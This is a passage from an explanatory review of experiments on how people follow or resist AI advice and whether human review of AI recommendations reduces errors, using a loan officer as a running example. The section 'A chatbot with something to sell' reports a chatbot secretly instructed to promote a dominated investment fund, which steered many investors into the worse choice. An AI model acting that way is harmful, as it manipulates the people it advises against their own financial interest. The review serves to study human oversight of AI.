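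Merkle (2025), in *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*, found evidence of both preferences. In three experiments with real money and 1,176 participants, people who received investment recommendations from ChatGPT followed them more often and were more satisfied with them than people who received recommendations from a financial professional. But when participants could choose their adviser, most picked the professional. Merkle suggests that people are unsure what AI can do until they see its recommendations. Participants may have responded to the content of the advice as well as to who it was said to come from, so their preference for ChatGPT's advice isn't quite the effect that Logg and colleagues found.

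Merkle's participants also appreciated AI less when they could see how their investments were doing along the way. Investments can fall after good advice and rise after bad advice, so the interim results distracted people from the quality of the recommendation.

People seem to be averse to AI advice even when they have a decision to make. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis in which people generally preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to accept it, but showed no significant preference when they only evaluated it as bystanders. Qin and colleagues likewise found less appreciation of AI in people's behaviour than in their attitudes. The preference for humans was weaker when the decision felt remote, such as when it had little personal relevance.

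People also become more cautious as they hand over more control. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants were significantly more likely to refuse any AI adviser when it would act for them than when it would only advise them on the same task. A lender that asks its officers whether they like "the AI" may therefore get different answers depending on whether they picture it recommending a decision or automatically rejecting an application.

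### What people say and what they do

The psychologists Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes made the most direct comparison of stated preference with behaviour, in three experiments with over 1,250 people, published in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*. *Ненавидите нейросети?* (Russian for "Do you hate neural networks?"; Antipov, 2026) reports that most participants said they would prefer financial advice from a person to advice from AI. Participants then made a provisional investment with real money at stake, received a recommendation from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser, and could change the amount.

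The AI's recommendations influenced the final investments about as much as the human ones did. In one experiment that also measured trust, people who trusted AI less were more eager to choose a human adviser, but AI advice did not influence them any less.

The preference was mild in two earlier experiments by Musso and Kappes, probably the first two of these three. *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2023) measured it on a scale from 0 (a strong preference for AI) to 100 (a strong preference for a human), with 50 meaning indifference. The average in the first experiment was about 57. Participants moved 43% of the way towards the advice in an average round. How much they said beforehand they intended to follow each source predicted their behaviour better than their preference did.

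An average of 57 reflects little aversion, so it is less surprising that the two kinds of advice had similar effects. But Musso (2024), in a conference abstract of the same title, reports that people who strongly preferred one source made more use of its advice. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a slight dislike of AI offers little protection against its influence, but weaker evidence about someone with a strong dislike, such as an officer who detests the model.

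*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse mismatch. The researchers entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some people discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest received no advice. People rated ChatGPT much higher than the human advisers for rationality (d = 0.98) and trustworthiness (d = 0.92). But average donations did not differ significantly: £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice.

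The advice may have influenced participants even though donations were similar, because ChatGPT and the human advisers recommended similar amounts. When ChatGPT named a sum in conversation, it suggested £36.70 on average, compared with £35.90 for the human advisers. It had adapted to the people it was talking to, since when asked directly how to split the money, it gave everything to charity all 20 times. The data are also consistent with a modest reduction in donations after talking to ChatGPT. The human advisers were ordinary participants who wrote about 65 words per conversation, against ChatGPT's 525, so the ratings are weak evidence of how ChatGPT would compare with a professional.

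In experiments described in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants debated matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise, with a language model that some of them believed was a person. Those who knew it was AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people in pilot studies thought that AI couldn't hold an opinion or that its position was fixed, so they saw little point in trying to persuade it. If officers feel the same way about a model that defends its score in conversation, they may never raise the objection about the roadworks.

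Surveys find a similar mix of doubt and use. *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers* (Landymore, 2026) reports a Pew Research poll which found that American adults had overwhelmingly negative views of AI while using it more than ever. *Most Americans still trust financial advisors over AI tools* (Revell, 2026) reports a Gallup study which found that about 18% of Americans use AI tools for financial guidance, with less confidence in them than in human advisers. These findings are not inconsistent, because people can distrust a chatbot but still ask it a question and check the answer.

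Relying on unchecked AI answers would be hard to reconcile with distrust of AI. *Clients with advisors more likely to act on unchecked AI answers* (Almazora, 2026) reports a consumer study by Evergreen.ai, which found that investors who already pay for financial advice are the most likely to act on AI answers without checking them. The finding doesn't show whether these investors distrust AI, because they may expect their human adviser to catch any serious mistake. Evergreen.ai also sells an AI advice app, so it has an interest in the subject.

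### Whether either tendency is irrational

Losing confidence in a model after one mistake can be reasonable. Suppose the officer thinks there is a 90% chance that a new model is good and errs in 5% of cases, and a 10% chance that it is poor and errs in 40%. Its expected error rate is 8.5%, which is lower than the 15% rate of a colleague the officer has known for years. Then the model misjudges the florist. A poor model is eight times as likely to make a mistake as a good one, so the chance that this one is good falls to 53%, and its expected error rate rises to about 21%. The officer should now prefer the colleague. The same mistake by the colleague would change the officer's estimate of the colleague's error rate very little, because the officer already knows the colleague's record.

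But the model's successes have to count as well. If its next ten predictions are correct, the chance that it is good rises to 99%, and the officer should go back to using it, though someone who remembers only the florist won't do so.

This is why Dietvorst's participants who saw both records are the best evidence of an irrational aversion. They knew how they and the model had done on the same students, and they could earn money for accuracy. Part of their reluctance may still be excusable, since 15 predictions are a small sample. If the model were close enough to earn the dollar 20% of the time and a participant 10%, and their successes were independent, the participant would get at least as many hits as the model in about 30% of 15-prediction trials. That excuse doesn't apply to participants who saw the model do better and still avoided it. They also couldn't count on improving with practice,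 because they got no feedback during the ten predictions that counted.

Algorithm appreciation is harder to fault on the evidence from Logg and colleagues. Their participants didn't know that other people were seeing the same advice under a different label. Without a track record for either source, it is sensible to give an algorithm's estimate somewhat more weight, because formulas have often matched or beaten human judgement. But the officer would be making a mistake by following the model despite knowing that it does badly with cash businesses.

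Musso and Kappes did not test whether the AI's recommendations in the investment experiments were accurate. It would be reasonable for the two advisers to influence participants equally if they were equally accurate, but unfortunate if one was much worse, so the result can't show whether participants were rational. The donation experiment has no correct answer to compare participants' choices with.

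People want more than accuracy from an adviser. MIT Sloan reports on three experiments that presented human and AI advisers as similarly competent. Most people preferred the human and would pay more for one, but the preference reversed when they would have to reveal something embarrassing. Neither choice is irrational. A baker who missed payments may want a person to listen if the roadworks were to blame, but may prefer to tell a machine about a gambling habit.

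## Following wrong advice and learning from feedback

A loan officer who would rather ask a colleague may still act on the model's score when it is wrong. Long before chatbots, researchers found a similar problem in pilots and others who monitor automated equipment. They call it *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of one's own checks. It can lead a pilot to make an error of commission, such as shutting down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning although the other instruments look normal, or an error of omission, such as overlooking a real fire because no warning came on.

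Loan officers can make both errors. They might refuse a sound borrower because of a bad score, despite healthy bank statements in the file, or miss forged accounts because the score looked safe. Several experiments from 2026 examine the first error with advisers that can also argue for their answers.

### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

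Participants solved seven such puzzles, and some participants could ask a chatbot on the same screen. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, always with a short explanation. Nobody had to consult it or follow its advice.

In the first of three experiments (359 participants), people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they gave its answer 80% of the time.

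Shaw and Nave define *cognitive surrender* as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that it replaces one's own reasoning. They contrast it with offloading, in which people delegate part of a task but keep thinking about the whole, as when an accountant uses a calculator. They consider automation bias narrower because it refers to particular errors rather than a general habit of depending on the machine.

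The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's harm. Its wrong answers were the tempting ones, and people without a chatbot missed 54% of the puzzles, presumably often by giving those same answers. The difference in accuracy between the groups is a better measure. Wrong advice reduced accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5%, or about 14 fewer correct answers per 100.

It is also hard to tell from an answer how much thought went into it. Shaw and Nave count it as surrender whenever someone consults the chatbot and adopts its wrong answer, but some of those people may have read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing.

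The chatbot also made people more confident. Those who had it rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those who didn't, although about half of its answers were wrong. People who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle, which reduced unaided accuracy from 47% to 33%. Under that limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71% of the puzzles when it was right and 12% when it was wrong. These people chose to use it, so they may differ from the others. Across all three experiments (1,372 participants), people who trusted AI more were more easily misled, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test or enjoyed effortful thinking were less so.

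Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", since deferring to a system that is usually better may be the best policy. They found that people's accuracy depends heavily on the chatbot's accuracy, but this would also be true of people who deferred for good reasons.

### The loss of "I don't know"

A loan officer who is unsure about a baker's application can ask the baker for more documents or pass the file to someone who knows the trade, instead of choosing between the model's answer and their own. Doing so requires *suspended judgement*, which means declining to answer because one doesn't know enough.

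*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) measured this in five experiments with 3,132 participants. The researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, and chose a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, that almost always got them wrong.

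In one experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, compared with 3% for those who could request an AI answer. In the conditions without payment, pooled across the experiments that recorded accuracy, the share of correct answers fell from 27% to 9%. Confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 in the experiment that measured it.

The fall in correct answers matters more than the fall in "I don't know" answers. People gave about 18 fewer correct answers per 100 questions, so some must have given up an answer that they knew or would have guessed. If the AI had only filled gaps in people's knowledge, errors would have replaced "I don't know" answers, and the number of correct answers would not have fallen.

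The students in Yaniv's experiment seem to have done the opposite, moving their estimates only about a quarter of the way towards other people's dates. But they had already written down their own estimates. Someone trying to remember a turtle in an animated film may have no answer of their own to defend when the AI replies.

Whether it is sensible to delegate to a tool depends on what people could know about it, and nobody told these participants that the tool's answers were wrong. The tool's unreliability therefore doesn't rule out sensible delegation, contrary to what Marcoccia and colleagues argue. In the conditions without payment, there was also no penalty for a wrong answer, so participants had little reason to leave a question blank.

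### Paying people to be right

Three of the five film experiments also tested what happens when errors cost money. Some participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. If $p$ is the probability of being right, the expected gain from answering, in cents, is

$$10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10$$

which is positive only if $p$ is above 50%. People should therefore decline unless they think that their answer, or the AI's, is more likely right than wrong.

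The table shows two experiments that reminded people of the payments at every question. In one, they could request the AI's answer, and in the other, it appeared automatically.

| Condition | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request, no payment | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| On request, payment | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
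| Automatic, no payment | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Automatic, payment | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Payment made people with AI somewhat more careful. Where they had a choice, they requested its answer for 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. But in the second row, people with AI were still wrong on 76% of the questions, right on 16%, and declined 8%. They lost about 36 cents over the six questions, while people without AI lost about 3 cents.

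In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each puzzle they solved, and told them after every answer whether it was right. These participants rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for those without rewards or feedback. They also accepted correct advice slightly more often (92% instead of 88%), so they had become better at telling correct advice from wrong advice, not simply more suspicious.

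Even with financial rewards and feedback, people solved only 46% of the puzzles when the chatbot was set to be wrong, compared with 64% on their own. The same participants received both the rewards and the feedback, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

Older research on automation supports this. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2000 study by Linda Skitka and others, which found that people made fewer errors of commission when they were accountable for their accuracy. A lender could try this by judging officers on how their loans turn out, though it would have to count mistaken refusals as well as defaults, or officers would learn to refuse too many applicants. A loan officer also has far more at stake than 10 cents, and none of these experiments shows whether larger stakes would close the rest of the gap.

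### A chatbot with something to sell

In the experiments so far, the AI's errors benefited no one, but *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) studied advice that favours a particular product. Its 3,700 participants included investors, human advisers and people standing in for a bank. Each investor first decided how much of 100 units of play money to put into an index fund in each of six periods, and then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. The play money converted into real pay.

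Provider A charged 2 units for each purchase and kept 9% of the final value. Provider B charged 6 units and kept 3%. Someone who invests $x$ units per period therefore keeps

$$A: (x - 2) \times 0.91 \qquad B: (x - 6) \times 0.97$$

before the index multiplies both by the same factor. With 50 units, A leaves 43.7 and B leaves 42.7, so A is better. With 100 units, A leaves 89.2 and B leaves 91.2, so B is better. For each amount, the worse fund is *dominated*, which means that it pays less whatever the market does. Nobody can defend choosing it as a matter of taste or attitude to risk.

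Without advice, 64% of investors chose the better of two funds. Others had to consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly instructed to promote one of them. The share choosing the better fund was 87% when the chatbot promoted it and 34% when the chatbot promoted the dominated fund.

Another group learned that the chatbot came from their bank and that a participant representing the bank would earn a bonus depending on their choice, but not which choice would trigger the bonus. This warning made no detectable difference. In this group, 90% chose the better fund when the chatbot recommended it, and 35% chose it when the chatbot recommended the worse one. Human advisers who earned a commission for a successful recommendation had less influence. The corresponding figures for them were 80% and 49%.

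The investors in the bank group had less of an excuse than the film participants, because they knew that their adviser might not be on their side and they could check its claims. With 100 units, A's charges come to 2% plus 9% and B's to 6% plus 3%, which takes a few seconds to add up. But choosing the dominated fund with 100 units cost only about 6 pence on average, out of total earnings of about £4.46, so many people may have decided that checking wasn't worth the trouble.

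In a press release from the University of Bayreuth (2026), Herweg argues that being open about the use of AI is not enough, and that providers should have to align the AI's advice with customers' interests. The experiment supports the first claim, at least for short, general warnings. A warning that named the fund the bank wanted to sell might work better.

### Learning how reliable an adviser is

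People might learn to discount a bad adviser if they used it for longer. Jones and colleagues tested this by having students hold five conversations with a language model, each about a question with two possible answers. In the first four, the model either always argued for the correct answer or always argued for the wrong one. Only some students learned the correct answer after each conversation.

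In the version with the hardest test, students had originally answered the fifth question correctly and with great confidence, and the model always argued for the wrong answer. Among students who had received feedback, 67% adopted the wrong answer if the model had been right four times, and 21% did if it had been wrong four times. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. When students were instead unsure about the fifth question and had received no feedback, about 90% adopted the model's answer regardless of its record.

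The students behind the 67% abandoned a correct answer, but following the model was a good bet given what they had just learned. The model had been right four times out of four, while two of their own four confident answers had been wrong. A simple way to estimate accuracy from such a short record is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives 5/6, or 83%, for the model and 3/6, or 50%, for the student. If their errors are independent, the model is right in 83% of disagreements between them.

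In one experiment, 61% of students who had seen the model fail four times in a row still adopted its answer to a fifth question they felt unsure about. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance, since they had little confidence in their first answer. But this result is harder to excuse because, with only two options, an adviser who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, since you can choose the other option. These students also rated the model as unreliable, at 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 7. The exact percentage is uncertain because the group had only 37 students, who weren't paid for accuracy.

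Students without feedback did notice some falsehoods. In the first four conversations of the harder version, those who disagreed with the model adopted its view 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But they were no more sceptical of the model on the last question after resisting a false argument. Similarly, a loan officer might override one odd score and still accept the next without question.

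### Reinterpreting stated confidence

People can learn how to interpret an adviser's stated confidence, as well as whether the adviser is good or bad. In Li and Steyvers (2026), *Learning to Trust*, 200 participants learned to interpret an AI's confidence over 50 rounds. In each round, they watched coloured dots for one second, saw which colour the AI chose as more common and how confident it was, and judged whether it was right. They were told the answer immediately afterwards. The colours were equally common, so the AI's stated confidence was the only useful clue.

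Some participants had an overconfident AI, which they should have believed only when its stated confidence was above 75%. Others had an underconfident AI, which they should have believed whenever its stated confidence was above 25%. Both groups adapted well. Between the first ten rounds and the last ten, accuracy rose from 55% to 87% with the overconfident AI and from 62% to 88% with the underconfident one.

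Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula:

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w \log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here $c$ is the AI's stated confidence, and $v$ is the person's estimate of the chance that the AI is right. The person's general trust in the AI is $b$, and $w$ is how much that estimate depends on $c$. The researchers estimate that $b$ started at about 0.6 on average, so people initially treated a stated confidence of 50% as a 65% chance of being right.

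After each round, $b$ moves by a fraction of the person's error. If the fraction is 0.2 and the AI is wrong after stating 50%, the error is 0.65 and $b$ falls by 0.13, from 0.60 to 0.47. The person will then treat a stated 50% as about 62%. A similar rule changes $w$.

One group had an AI whose confidence was reversed, so it was right more often when it reported low confidence. In this group, 44% of people failed to learn the pattern, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. People can therefore adjust more easily to an AI that exaggerates its confidence than to one whose confidence is reversed.

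Loan officers could in principle learn from feedback in the same way. They might find, for example, that when the model estimates a 14% risk for small bakeries, the real risk is closer to 8%. But the participants had an unusually easy task. They got feedback within seconds, 50 times in a row, and an ideal observer using the confidence figures could have been right 97% of the time. A loan officer would wait months to learn whether a loan went bad, and would get no such feedback on refused applicants.

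### Why wrong advice gets through

These experiments suggest that several causes work together, beginning with high initial trust. When adults in a later experiment disagreed with an adviser in their first conversation, a language model persuaded 83% of them and human advisers persuaded 50%. The model's influence declined only if it proved unreliable, whereas Jones and colleagues had expected people to start out wary and gain trust as it built a good record. Participants weren't told which kind of adviser they had, but nearly everyone who talked to the model guessed correctly, so they may have trusted it because it was AI. The model's messages were also about four times as long as the human advisers' and contained fewer needless falsehoods, which could explain the difference without any special trust in AI.

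How a model presents its answer also affects whether people follow it. In the harder version of the student experiment, conversations led 42% to adopt the wrong answer, compared with 17% for a one-line hint. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer makes people decide sooner that they know enough to respond. A web search might turn up two sources that disagree, giving the reader a reason to pause, while a chatbot often gives one definite answer. Their experiments can't separate this effect from trust or from a wish to save effort.

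Checking also takes time. Suppose it takes an officer 20 minutes to compare a score with the applicant's bank statements, which costs the lender $10, and that this catches half of all wrong scores. If a wrong score costs $3,000 on average, the expected benefit of checking is

$$0.5 \times 3{,}000 \times P(\text{score is wrong})$$

At an error rate of 10%, the check is worth $150 and the officer should do it, but at 0.5% it is worth only $7.50 and the officer should skip it. Even a perfectly rational officer therefore has less reason to look for errors when the model is more accurate, unless something in the file makes the score look doubtful.

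Feedback could correct all this, but it is often missing. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly ask AI about things they don't know, so its mistakes are hard for them to notice. The results of financial or career advice may take years to appear, and they also depend on many other things. If the baker gets a loan and defaults, the cause might be a bad score, more roadworks or a broken oven.

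### The objection from planted errors

Someone could object that these experiments make sensible people look foolish. The puzzle chatbot was wrong half of the time, the film answers were almost always wrong, and the fund chatbot was instructed to mislead. Current models usually do much better on such questions. When Greubel and colleagues asked the same model which fund was better without telling it to promote one, it was right in 99% of 1,000 tests. Marcoccia and colleagues put their film questions to three newer models, which often answered correctly. People used to good answers will naturally trust the next one, so secretly giving them a bad one shows only that they can be tricked.

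The puzzle results support part of this objection. If the chatbot is right with probability $q$, and people respond to right and wrong advice as they did in the first experiment, they will solve

$$71.0\,q + 31.5\,(1-q)$$

percent of the puzzles. This exceeds the unaided 45.8% whenever $q$ is above about 36%. People with the chatbot therefore did better overall even in the experiment itself, where $q$ was about one half and they solved about 51%. With a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, the same behaviour would give 69%. That is much better than working alone, but well below the 95% that people would get by always asking the chatbot and adopting its answer. Behaviour that looks like over-reliance in the laboratory could be under-reliance at home.

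Participants also had no way to know in advance how often the AI would be wrong. Hullman and colleagues found similar gaps in many earlier experiments. This excuses participants for most of the film and puzzle results, but it doesn't excuse the students who adopted the model's answer after seeing it fail four times in a row. It only partly excuses the bank's customers, because they had been warned.

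But the objection mostly concerns whether people are foolish to defer. The oversight argument depends instead on what happens when the AI is wrong. Researchers plant errors to find out, because if a model errs in 1% of cases, they would need 30,000 answers to observe 300 errors. Suppose the lender's model is wrong about 50 of 1,000 applicants and officers accept 80% of its wrong recommendations. They catch 10 errors and let 40 through. If a better model is wrong about only 10 applicants, officers who behave the same way catch 2 errors and let 8 through. The lender is much better off because the model improved, but the officers still miss four out of five errors.

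They might miss even more. Research on automation has found that people scrutinise an aid less as they come to trust it, and an officer who has seen 200 good scores in a row has good reason to check less carefully. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" disappears to the same degree when the AI is usually right.

A low average error rate can also hide the cases where people most need to be careful. All three newer models got one film question wrong, about the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy, and users couldn't tell from the question that it was harder than the others. A capable model also doesn't protect people from a company that tells it what to sell. The fund chatbot could identify the better fund almost every time, but it misled people because it had instructions to.

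A lender could also plant errors to learn how its own officers behave. It could occasionally give them an old application whose outcome it knows, attach a deliberately wrong score, and tell them the result the same day. This would measure how many errors they catch and give them some of the feedback that lending normally lacks. The lender would have to keep such files rare, or tell officers how common they are, because officers who often saw wrong scores would learn to distrust a model that is usually right.

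## Whether a human check improves on AI alone

People who accept a chatbot's wrong answers to puzzles may also accept a credit model's wrong scores. The oversight argument builds on this with two premises:

1. A human check protects people from an AI's errors only if the checker can tell wrong recommendations from right ones.
2. People often can't.
3. So adding a person to an AI that is more accurate than they are helps little, and may make decisions worse.

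The conclusion may seem too strong, since catching a few errors is better than catching none. But officers also override correct recommendations. Suppose a model is right with probability $a$ on yes-or-no decisions, and the officer overrides a share $c$ of its wrong recommendations and a share $f$ of its correct ones. The officer improves on the model only if

$$(1-a)\,c > a f \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{c}{f} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

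With a model that is right 90% of the time, the officer must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a correct one for the review to reduce errors. Suppose the officer reviews 1,000 applications and overrides 40% of the 100 wrong recommendations and 5% of the 900 correct ones. The officer is eight times as likely to override a wrong one, but the review fixes 40 errors and creates 45, so the lender would make fewer errors without it. If the model were right 99% of the time, the officer would have to be more than 99 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation.

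The argument can therefore still hold with a weaker version of its second premise. Even officers who are fairly good at spotting errors can make decisions worse when they review a very accurate model's recommendations.

### Human-AI synergy

Researchers call it *human-AI synergy* when a person with AI does better than either the person or the AI alone. This is harder to achieve than *augmentation*, which only requires that people do better with AI than without it.

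*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On average, the combinations did better than people alone but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

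Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an update on generative AI, which includes language models, in *AutoAnalysis* in October 2026. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the figures. The two meta-analyses share almost no studies.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Comparisons with people alone | 370 | 1,955 |
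| Hedges' g against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Comparisons with the better of person and AI | 370 | 171 |
| Hedges' g against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The positive and negative results can both be true because they use different baselines. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and people using the AI with 69%. People using the AI were therefore 14 points more accurate than people alone but 4 points less accurate than the AI alone.

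The two figures in the 2026 column also come from different sets of comparisons, since fewer than one in ten tested the AI alone, and those experiments may be unusual in other ways. The stricter baseline is also slightly unfair to the combination of person and AI. If the two are about equally good, luck helps decide which of them scores higher in a given experiment, and the combination then has to beat a score that luck has raised. But luck can't explain the losses in cases like the hotel reviews, where the AI was far ahead.

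Automating the update could introduce errors, because an agent can misread a study and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The 2024 review found the same pattern, which is reassuring.

The average in the 2024 data also combines opposite results. People working with AI did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In a bird-classification task by the researchers behind the hotel experiment, the AI was again 73% accurate. People classified 81% of the pictures correctly alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

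If so, the oversight argument is strongest where the performance argument is true. A lender can expect its officers' review to help if they make better decisions than its model, but has more reason to worry if it bought the model because it makes better decisions than they do.

A lender needs to know what its own officers add, and neither average can predict that. A statistic called $I^2$ measures *heterogeneity*, the share of the variation in results that reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. In the 2026 data it is about 93% for augmentation and 94% for synergy, so almost all of the variation is real, though $I^2$ doesn't measure how widely the effects vary. If the true effects were normally distributed around −0.35 with a standard deviation of 0.8, about a third of all settings would show synergy despite the negative average.

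### Judges who override risk scores

The best field evidence on overrides comes from bail decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States where judges see a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain, which they may override. This let them observe how judges use the score, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues had simulated an algorithm that decides without a judge.

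The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. A judge who overrides the algorithm only out of leniency therefore does exactly as well as an equally lenient algorithm, and a judge does worse only by choosing the wrong people to release. Because no one can observe what detained defendants would have done if released (the "selective labels" problem), the researchers estimated it from similar defendants who came before other judges.

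When judges overrode the algorithm, misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) rose by 2.4 percentage points among released defendants. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% could have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

By law, judges in this city must consider only the risk of misconduct, and the results were similar for different kinds of misconduct and different groups of defendants. Both facts weigh against the objection that judges pursue goals that the algorithm ignores.

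The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so they seem to have done better because of how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted after hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence, detaining more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases.

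A rule against overrides would therefore improve most judges' decisions and worsen those of the best. A court would have to identify the best judges from the results of their past overrides, because they had similar experience, demographics and political affiliations to the rest. The only notable difference was that fewer of them had worked in law enforcement.

### Radiologists with AI predictions

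Judges may have poor information, but radiologists are trained to read the same images as the AI. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI saw only the X-ray. A panel of five experienced specialists set the standard for a correct diagnosis.

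The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Clinical history, which the AI lacked, made the radiologists more accurate. Yet the AI's predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a disease was absent, but reduced it when the AI was unsure.

Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own although both came largely from the same image. The model that best fits their behaviour is roughly

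$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = 0.88\,\log\frac{h}{1-h} + 0.26\,\log E$$

where $h$ is the radiologist's own estimate that a disease is present, $p$ is the estimate after seeing the AI's prediction, and $E$ is how much that prediction would multiply the odds if it were independent evidence.

Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, and $E$ is 4. Independent evidence should raise the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%, but the formula gives only about 30%. If the AI reacted only to a shadow that the radiologist had already taken into account, the estimate should stay at 20%, so even the smaller increase to 30% is a mistake.

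The second error, double counting, is what makes AI advice harmful. Radiologists who only underweighted the AI would move in the right direction but not far enough, so seeing its advice would never make them worse off. Telling them to trust the AI more would not correct the double counting. Paying them for accuracy made no significant difference either.

The AI in this experiment dates from 2019, so the results are weak evidence of how today's systems compare with radiologists. But the double counting is a human error, and radiologists could also make it with a newer system that reads the same image.

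### Doctors and patients with language models

Trials with language models give more varied results. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with access to a language model and 74% for those with only their usual resources, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

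Medical students can gain much more from AI. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial with 68 students, 77.5% of diagnoses were correct with a language model and 32.4% without. This is strong evidence that the model improved students' diagnoses, but a comparison with unaided students can't show whether their own judgement added anything to the model's answers.

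Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and whether to seek care. Some used one of three language models, and the rest used whatever they normally would, usually a web search. When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, and the group that didn't use them did better.

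Part of this loss came before people had any AI advice to check. The models named a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, apparently because people left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message was incomplete. AI alone was not really an option for these users, because a patient at home has no doctor-written description to paste in.

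The rest of the loss fits the oversight argument better. On average, the models suggested about two conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 39% were correct, so people were barely better than chance at picking the good suggestions. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old by the standards of late 2026. Better models may ask for the missing symptoms, but that would do less to help people pick the good suggestions.

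### When the person adds something

Other experiments have found that people and AI do better together than either does alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026), 69 people ran a simulated shop and decided how much stock to order. A language model helped by a standard ordering formula scored 0.482 on a scale of profit. People who read its recommendation and reasoning and then placed the order themselves scored 0.534. They could step in when the model failed to detect a missing shipment. When people only gave the model general guidance every four rounds, the score was 0.464, no better than without them.

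Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions alone and then in conversation with a language model. People got 55.5% right alone and GPT-4o got 71%, while people working with GPT-4o scored higher than either. They also improved on questions the AI couldn't solve by itself, so they weren't just copying its answers.

Riedl and Weidmann then applied their method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received fixed advice and couldn't reply to it. On every question that the AI got wrong, people with the advice did worse than people without it. Conversation may therefore make checking easier, because a person can ask the AI to repeat a step or point out a contradiction. But in the experiments with planted errors, conversation made wrong advice more persuasive. The results may differ because the models in those experiments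 had instructions to defend an answer and Riedl and Weidmann's models did not.

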